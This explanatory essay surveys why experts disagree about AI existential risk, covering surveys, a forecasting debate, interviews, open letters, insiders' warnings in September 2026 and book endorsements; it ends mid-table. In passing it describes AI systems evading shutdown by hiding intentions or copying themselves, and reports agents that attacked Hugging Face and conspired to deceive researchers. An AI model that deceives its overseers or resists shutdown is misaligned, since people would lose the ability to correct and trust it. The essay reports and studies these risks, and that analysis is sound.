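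Specialists may be right even if selection explains some of their views. People who suspect that a bridge is unsafe may be more likely to become bridge inspectors, but they may also learn things about the bridge that drivers don't know. To separate the effects of selection and learning, researchers would have to question people before they specialised and again several years later. The summit survey questioned people only once, after they had become leaders.

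The attendees held varied views despite being a selected group. Respondents who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). On average, respondents slightly favoured spending a smaller share of their community's resources on the risk of AI takeover, but 43 of the 59 wanted to spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to establish a permanent dictatorship.

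### Does familiarity make people worried?

If safety specialists are worried because of what they have learned, other experts might become more worried if they learned it too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* examines this idea most directly. Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and the 111 who took part rated their familiarity with various concepts and their agreement with nine statements.

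One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the technical name for the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Only 21% of respondents said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The summary at the start of Field's paper states that only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results do not support this.)

Field found two clusters of beliefs among respondents. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Other respondents saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The table gives average answers for three professional groups, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

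| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

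The groups nearly agree that advanced AI will develop drives of its own, but they disagree far more about whether an off switch would solve the problem. Specialists often argue that a capable system would foresee and prevent an attempt to switch it off, for example by hiding its intentions or copying itself elsewhere. A researcher who pictures today's software running on a company's own computers has less reason to worry about this.

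The "tool" and "agent" clusters are also less rigid than their names suggest. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. Perhaps they think the danger is real but smaller than the people who warn about it most loudly claim.

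Respondents familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The difference looks larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But only 23% of the 111 respondents, or about 26 people, were familiar with it, so the 15% represents about four people.

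Safety researchers may also account for part of these correlations. Most of those in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey, and they would naturally know the terms and worry about the risk. There were very few of them, apparently only seven, since their averages in the table are all multiples of one seventh.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The survey cannot establish this, because it measured familiarity and concern at the same time. Reading about the subject may make people worried, worried people may read more about it, or a third factor, such as having friends who work on AI safety, may lead to both. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation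 would emerge.

In one part of the study, Field tested for cause and effect by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short texts, including a passage on alignment by Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose a little after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part, about 22 per text, and they read for less than five minutes. The experiment could have detected a very large effect, but it cannot show whether months of study would change someone's mind.

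Results from other surveys are mixed on whether people more familiar with the subject give higher risk estimates. In ESPAI, respondents who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, at the start of the Harvard event, people who had already heard more about existential risk gave no higher estimates than people who had heard less. That audience had chosen to attend a talk on the danger, so it probably didn't include newcomers with little interest in it.

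### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a better test of whether more information would settle the matter. It brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried participants were all experts in the field, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks both groups read, debated online and by video, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

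| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

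The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the initial gap does not show how divided experts are in general. The gap narrowed little, and misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Many of those who did revise their estimates did not attribute the change to the debate. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

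The two groups agreed that AI would probably outperform people at most mental work this century, but disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics thought such AI might take centuries to displace humanity, partly because some tasks would still need people and AI would also need physical abilities. They doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that could lead to extinction, and they expected society to respond better to the danger. They also thought killing every human would remain hard.

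Over a thousand years the groups' estimates were much closer, at 30% and 40%. That question covered large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so the groups may still disagree about extinction in the long run. Still, much of their disagreement seems to be about when serious harm would come. Someone who expects it in 2600 can reasonably think catastrophe by 2100 is very unlikely, and it would be misleading to call that person unconcerned about AI.

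The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would reduce the disagreement between the groups. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants by about 1.2 percentage points, or roughly 5%. The sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but expected to change their minds if they saw AI behave dangerously.

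In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hinton notes that the agents had been told to exploit a software flaw, and that they worked together and conspired to deceive the researchers about what they were doing (Ma). Hiding an attack is different from surviving a shutdown, the result described in the crux, but it is the kind of evidence the sceptics had said they wanted. LEAP's ninth round had closed in June, so its forecasts do not show whether superforecasters became more worried afterwards.

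The two groups based their forecasts on different starting assumptions. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of many other large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that the worried participants put more trust in arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future.

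That doubt is reasonable, because each additional requirement makes the outcome less likely. If catastrophe requires five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 33%. But the worried group thought that survival requires many things to go right. If it requires five, with the same 80% chance for each, the risk is 67%. The groups disagreed about which outcome to expect unless something prevents it, and they had little relevant history to help them decide.

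### Inside and outside the laboratories

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI specialists about a narrower question, the automation of AI research, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked what would happen if AI systems could contribute substantially to building the next generation of frontier models. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI would design a better successor faster than the last, until the process no longer needed people.

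Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. A common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other danger. In 17 interviews, participants worried that progress would outpace people's ability to understand or regulate it. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself through automated research.

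The figure of 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. People who think the subject is silly are less likely to write about it or spend an hour discussing it. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the count.

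Participants at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, through steady improvements in AI's ability to code and complete longer tasks. Academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will prove important. AI's recent success in mathematics only partly answers this doubt, because a computer can check a proof more easily than it can check whether a new research direction is worth years of work.

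The participants gave several explanations for the divide. Laboratory staff said they had watched AI improve firsthand and had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Their managers also encouraged them to discuss the risks. Academics said that their colleagues remember decades of broken promises about AI and that their profession rewards criticism. One professor said, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." Another participant said that an academic who raised the subject could be dismissed as a crackpot.

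Those pressures could make academics too sceptical, but laboratory staff face pressures too. Their employers depend on investors, who may reward ambitious predictions, and people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to leave a university for an AI company. Direct experience, professional culture, money and selection would all widen the gap between the two groups, so the interviews cannot show how much each contributes.

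Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release it to the public. This matters for the argument that AI will spread like a normal technology, because slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay work inside a laboratory. But 11 participants mentioned limits on computing power, which would still apply there. A post by two Anthropic staff, quoted in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), argued that faster AI research would not immediately transform industry or society, since some things, such as what a drug does over decades of use, cannot be learned through more intelligence alone.

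The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks experts often disagree because they are imagining different events. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an AI safety meeting that had to list the conditions under which letting AI improve itself would be acceptable. Everyone in the group was sceptical, yet their suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes.

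Conitzer describes three kinds of AI that a successful process might produce. The first is a much stronger version of today's AI that still acts mainly through computers. The second runs factories and robots by itself but reasons in ways people can follow. The third understands the world through concepts people cannot grasp, so asking people for their opinion would be like asking a dog which country its owner should move to. Better cybersecurity would help a good deal with the first but hardly at all with the third. Conitzer doubts that anyone has thought carefully enough about which to expect.

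Even experts who imagine the same event and know equally little about it may give different probabilities. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that a person has only partly seen. One of its six faces definitely has a star and three others might have one. The person could answer 1 in 6 when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, counting only the star they know about, or 4 in 6 when asked whether a star *could* come up. Two experts who know equally little about superintelligence might likewise give 17% and 67%, and neither would learn anything from the other's number until they explained whether they had counted outcomes that are merely possible.

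## What do experts commit themselves to when they sign a statement or speak out?

The organisers of open letters leave out probabilities, which avoids the problem that different people's estimates aren't comparable. This lets people with very different views sign the same text, but makes their signatures hard to interpret. Personal warnings are usually more specific. In September 2026 several came from people who build the most advanced AI, and commentators disagreed about whether working in the industry made them more or less credible.

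### Four statements and four requests

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter made headlines but didn't affect the pace of the industry, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Signers had to believe that a short pause would do more good than harm, but not that AI was likely to kill anyone, since a person worried about jobs or misinformation might also want a delay.

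The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement followed two months later. Its signers wanted the risk of extinction to be a priority but requested no specific action. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, finds it paradoxical that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed while aggressively pursuing the technology. But signing did not commit them to opposing AI development. Even people who think the risk is small have a reason to sign, since a 1% chance of killing about 8 billion people means about 80 million expected deaths. Someone who puts the risk at 50% might still refuse to sign, perhaps because a statement with no demands lets companies look responsible without changing what they do.

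In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new, much stronger statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. More than 1,000 experts and public figures signed, including Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry. The statement lists economic upheaval, threats to civil liberties and loss of control as well as extinction, so people could sign for several reasons.

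Supporters also understood the request differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told reporters that it wasn't a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. How strict the proposal is depends on how soon its conditions could be met. If experts remain as divided as they are now, they might never reach a broad consensus, which would make the ban permanent. A signer who expects agreement within five years has supported something closer to a delay.

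The fourth statement came from employees of the leading AI companies, who in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The website of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signers, though news reports give slightly higher totals. The signers include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They see a real risk that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it, but the statement does not mention extinction.

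The AI workers also did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted companies to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party checking that rivals did the same. Someone could support this without thinking that an AI catastrophe is likely.

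| Statement | Who signed | What they requested | What they could reject and still sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Researchers and technology figures | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | That AI threatens human survival |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of AI researchers and several chief executives | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Any particular law or pause |
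| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Over 1,000 experts and public figures | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Limits on other kinds of AI |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,171 employees of AI companies | Government help in developing the means to slow down | Any slowdown now |

Some signers of *Pacing the Frontier* added personal comments, which show how much disagreement one text can cover. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must slow down to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that *if* AI will be as transformative as electricity, people should be intentional about how they introduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, to argue that it is a normal technology. Gao and Weidinger may well have similar views, but their signatures alone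 don't show whether they do. Only 76 people left comments, so the opinions of more than 90% of the signers are unknown beyond the text they signed.

Like the extinction statement, the list leaves out anyone who declined to sign, but it shows that concern about the pace of automated research extends beyond safety teams to executives who decide what their companies build.

### Three weeks in September

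On 6 September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing towards AI that builds better versions of itself was risky. He favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Pachocki also argued that people will need more powerful AI to make later systems safe, which is a reason to keep building.

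Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of teaching a model from large amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were caught in a race to build superintelligence first.

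His argument was narrower than many headlines suggested. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not make such a decision alone. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners in the future.

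Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that night that Coxon was correct. Hubinger himself put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

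On Wednesday 9 September, Paul Christiano joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He warned about losing control of superintelligence and put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Without that statement, readers could have taken his appointment as a sign that he trusted the company.

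By Thursday, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop". When reporters asked President Trump the same day whether he had concerns about extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any." He was worried about losing the AI race to China, which he thought was about a year behind the United States. The European Commission called for international rules that week (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety (Fortune, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators.

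Anthropic did not respond as a company at first. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This prediction is alarming, but it is not about extinction. Wheatley (2026) makes clear in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted more time between major advances to test new models, not a halt. Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

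Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei within hours and made the same promise about evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. None of the three had to specify how fast AI development should go. An executive can sincerely support "pacing the frontier" while their company releases a new model the same month, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did.

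The next appeal came mainly from mathematicians, whose field was changing very quickly because of AI. On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president to express "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and its implications for humanity. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the following day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). The signers wanted the Society to declare the pace of development an emergency. A person could support this because they fear extinction, or because they think universities and governments can't adapt in time.

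Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, went further than signing a letter by moving into AI safety. In a lecture that July, he had predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, producing new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls such confident forecasts irresponsible, because proving theorems is only part of mathematics and the predictions demoralise young researchers. A leading mathematician gives up far more by changing fields than by signing a statement, so Tsimerman's move is better evidence that he takes the problem seriously. But it does not show how likely he thinks catastrophe is, since someone who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably decide that the problem matters more than any theorem.

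At the end of the month, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released video testimonials from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI thought it was anybody's guess whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or kill everyone. Because Palisade was looking for people worried about AI, its videos can't show how many of the speakers' colleagues agree.

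Hubinger, Christiano and Nanda all gave probabilities between about 10% and 15%, but for different outcomes or time periods. Hubinger estimated the chance that all humans would die within ten years. Nanda estimated the chance of extinction, with no reported date. Christiano appears to have estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, which some people might survive, within three years. Only Hubinger's estimate can be compared directly with a survey question about extinction by a fixed date.

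### Confession or advertisement?

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Richard Seymour applies it to Coxon and Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that a technology that could destroy humanity must also seem important enough to deserve an enormous share of society's resources. The danger also becomes a reason to build it, because conscientious developers can tell themselves that worse people will do so if they don't. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar complaint in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), saying that a decade of such warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful.

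Seymour and Marcus both accept that the insiders mean what they say. They object to the effect of the warnings, so proof of sincerity doesn't answer their objection. Coxon may have resigned out of real fear and still helped convince investors that AI is extraordinarily powerful.

Other critics suspect deliberate marketing. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a gaffe or an attempt to sell through fear, weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The post would be a strange advertisement, because a company trying to profit from fear would presumably claim both that AI is dangerous and that it knows how to make it safe, and Hubinger denied the second part. AI companies also have less risky ways to show how powerful their products are. On the day Coxon resigned, according to Klainerman, OpenAI revealed that its AI had solved another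 Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes.

The fear also predates the share sale. Seymour himself notes that it was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. In ESPAI, academics gave the same median probability of disaster as industry staff, although most academics had no comparable stake in an AI company's valuation. Commercial motives may affect how loudly people in the industry express their concern, but they can't be its only source.

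**Executives** have the most to gain from a warning. After Amodei's essay, Anthropic's policy chief called for a national law requiring tests of frontier models and for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China. Required testing might burden small rivals more than Anthropic, and blocking chip sales would hold back foreign ones. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in his own company. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has long called Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning it uses fear to get rules that favour it (Fortune (2026)).

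But the same rules would let a government block Anthropic's own models, which would hurt the company if it expects to have the best ones. An executive who believed in the danger might publish nearly the same essay as one who wanted to hamper competitors, so such essays are weak evidence of what executives believe. A better test is what they do when caution would hurt their business. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the companies fail this test. He thinks they exaggerate how much each company's ability to slow down depends on the others, and that "if you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down".

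Anthropic plans to warn investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Companies must disclose risks before they sell shares to the public, and a lawyer may include a remote danger simply to prevent a later lawsuit. The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is either admitting its technology is this dangerous or trying to attract investors.

**Current staff** can know about unreleased models, but they also have jobs to lose, and how much they risk depends on the employer. Seymour describes Hubinger's post as officially sanctioned, while The Next Web stresses that the figure was a personal estimate, not a company forecast. Anthropic has built its reputation on concern about safety, so its employees may lose little by sounding worried. Speaking out may be harder at the companies Palisade's participants described, where colleagues celebrated building new models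 more than urging caution. If so, Nanda's warning from DeepMind is somewhat better evidence of conviction than the same words from Anthropic.

**People who resign** no longer need their employer's approval. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he could say that he had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he still owns shares in OpenAI. He could profit from those if talk of extinction raises the value of AI companies, but he also accused OpenAI of irresponsibility, which seems unlikely to raise its value. He also urged other researchers to consider resigning, which neither company would want.

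Former employees may have motives besides money, such as wanting attention or a new career in AI safety, or needing to justify leaving. Those who resign over the risk are also unrepresentative, because people who think it negligible have no reason to quit over it, and if they leave for better pay they don't announce it to millions of people. Former staff also can't see what their employers build next, so their knowledge soon becomes dated. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer, perhaps perfectly sincere, who was sure that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

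Those who dismiss the warnings have interests too. Trump wants American companies to stay ahead of China. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), Sacks and other members of the White House AI team came from wealthy parts of the technology industry. In 2025 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor, called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about systems he was building himself. If a financial interest disqualified a speaker, hardly anyone who knows the technology well would be left. Most of the Royal Society's fellows are outside the companies, but they also see less of what happens inside them.

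Sincere people can still be wrong. The science writer Philip Ball argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable, and that most of their predictions have failed (Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*). Marcus considers Coxon a good witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but sees little reason to think those people understand the world outside their technical field. He has never seen a convincing account of how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting power to killing every human.

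The same distinction applies to Hubinger's post. Few people are better placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and his admission that it doesn't is the most informative part of the post. His job gives him much less insight into whether governments would step in or how people would fight back, and his estimate of more than 10% depends on both.

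## How were the best-known books on AI risk endorsed and reviewed?

Hubinger's post gave a probability but left out most of the reasoning behind it. A book has room for that reasoning, but many people who hear about one see only its title, a few lines of praise and perhaps a review. The best-known books on the subject are Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Famous people recommended both, but many of them said less about the danger than a reader might assume from their names on the cover.

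### Who asks for praise, and who edits it

Months before publication, an author or publisher sends the manuscript to people whose names might help the book and asks for a few sentences. Endorsers are usually unpaid, though some know the author. People who dislike the book can ignore the request, and the publisher chooses which responses to print.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has been unusually open about this process. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares recalls cold-emailing famous people such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, few of whom answered. Distant personal connections worked far better. For example, a friend's childhood friend was the son of a well-connected economist, which helped the manuscript reach Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Most people who work in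 AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, including some who praised the book in private.

Soares thinks MIRI approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, so Soares must have counted Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary for homeland security, among the five. She wrote that readers don't have to agree with the book's prediction, so "strong praise" did not have to mean agreement. Nobody can work out how many people refused across the whole campaign, because MIRI's table of requests "quickly devolved into chaos".

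MIRI's staff say they chose most recipients because their endorsements would be helpful, and had expected several, including Bernanke, to disagree with the book. This is a better test of the book than asking only known allies, but the recipients were still far from a random sample.

The wording of an endorsement can also change after it arrives. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a long list of endorsements and a page of shorter versions. Spaulding's shorter version omits her remark about not having to agree. The book's media kit includes that remark but omits the first sentence of Yoshua Bengio's endorsement, in which he called the book's contents a "thought-provoking scenario". On Penguin's page for the book, the actor Stephen Fry appears to call it better than any other book on the subject. In the full version, he wrote only that its analogies and parables explain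 the complexities of AI better than any other book.

Some cuts weakened endorsements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that everyone should read the book and that he was 70% confident each reader would one day admit that people should have listened to its authors. The short version of his endorsement keeps only the recommendation. Shanahan's doubt that AI is on course to cause extinction appears in every version of his, so MIRI does not seem to have cut doubts systematically.

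Trade journals also review books before publication, mainly for booksellers and librarians deciding what to order. The publisher sends an advance copy, but the journal chooses the reviewer and the publisher can't withhold a bad review. These reviews are usually a single paragraph by a non-specialist. Kirkus Reviews was persuaded by the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the risk is high and time is short, but thought some scenarios extreme or unrealistic, including the hope that world leaders would cooperate. Publishers Weekly called the book a frightening warning that "deserves to be reckoned with", after complaining that it contained "precious few opposing viewpoints". An invited endorser would rarely make that complaint, and a publisher who quotes the review can leave it out.

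### *Superintelligence* and its famous readers

Bostrom's book is a dense philosophical study from a university press. He argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could gain decisive power over the future, and that people must solve the hard problem of giving it suitable goals before it exists. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in an endorsement that Bostrom had made a persuasive case that AI may be the most important issue humanity has ever faced. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, thought the book might change the minds of readers who dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI research, thought every intelligent person should read it.

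Elon Musk and Bill Gates brought Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to a much wider audience. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In January 2015 Gates said that he was concerned about superintelligence and did not understand why some people weren't, and he recommended the book later that year. The publisher then quoted both men in its publicity.

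Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher, complained in 2017 that the people who called AI an existential threat, such as Rees and the physicist Stephen Hawking, did not work in AI. His criticism is a fair warning about celebrity recommendations, but it doesn't apply to Russell or Nilsson, who had both spent their careers in the field.

Other critics attacked Bostrom's argument directly. The philosopher John Searle argued that computers have no beliefs or desires and therefore no motive to harm anyone. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought Bostrom exaggerated both the power that intelligence brings and the difficulty of making a machine behave ethically. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of a leading AI society when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni concluded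 that the experts did not see a threat. But he had asked about dates, and Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out in a reply that someone who expects superintelligence in 30 years may still be very worried about it.

People could praise Bostrom's warning about AI and still go on to build it. In February 2015 Sam Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic, and that December he and Musk helped to found OpenAI. Transformer's *Book Review* of the 2025 book describes a similar response to Yudkowsky's early writing, whose warnings about AI's power proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating".

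### Why a blunt title needed serious names

Soares announced the new book in May 2025 in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, passing on the publishers' advice that 10,000 advance orders would give it a good chance of reaching the bestseller lists. In June, MIRI published praise from Bernanke, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the geneticist George Church and four former national security officials. Further endorsements, including Bengio's, appeared in MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) on 16 September, when the book came out in the United States.

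Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, wrote in MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that he had assumed many people found the threat of extinction credible but far fewer would say so publicly, let alone endorse a book with such an "unapologetically blunt title". This now seemed less true than he had thought. Supporters who discussed his post online argued that newcomers who see the title first wonder whether the authors are cranks, and that an endorsement from a Nobel laureate or a retired general can settle that question quickly. They thought the same endorsements would have attracted much less attention on a book with a vague, inoffensive title.

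The title put some people off. The blogger Jeremy Williams (2026), in *Book review*, calls it hyperbolic and says the book wasn't on his list, though he had been reading books for and against AI all year.

Soares also hoped the endorsements would influence politicians. He asked a friend, who had helped draft a Californian AI safety bill, which names would most impress people in Washington, and the friend was surprised by how respectable the supporters were. Soares took this as a sign that people with very different backgrounds will accept a blunt argument made with conviction. But by late June, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately had endorsed it. Retired officials can associate themselves with the subject more easily than politicians who must face voters.

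### What 29 people put their names to

The longer list on the website and MIRI's release-day post together contain 29 endorsements. Only a few support the book's thesis that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear security adviser under President Obama, comes closest, writing that the authors make a compelling case that AI more capable than people would "almost certainly" lead to human annihilation. Church also appears to accept it, since he praised the book for showing how to prevent superhuman AI "from killing us all".

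More of the endorsers called the risk serious without saying how likely extinction is. The actor Mark Ruffalo called unchecked superhuman AI an existential threat. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive, called the current path "extremely dangerous". But in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, Shear disagreed "quite strongly" with Yudkowsky, while insisting that the reason Yudkowsky is wrong is subtle. Shear thinks that the danger comes from giving a superintelligent system a fixed goal and that developers should look for a way to avoid doing so.

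Others mainly recommended reading the book. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought it would help people understand why many consider superintelligence uniquely risky. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wanted readers to debate its ideas and keep its thesis in mind. Neither recommendation requires believing the book's thesis. Shanahan openly doubted the thesis but still thought the authors' proposals deserved serious consideration.

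Kokotajlo's 70% is the only probability in any of the 29 endorsements. It was his estimate of the chance that a reader would one day admit the authors had been right. A reader would have to be alive to do that, so the figure isn't a p(doom).

The following six endorsers are among the best known, and their wording varies a great deal.

| Endorser | On the danger | On the book |
|---|---|---|
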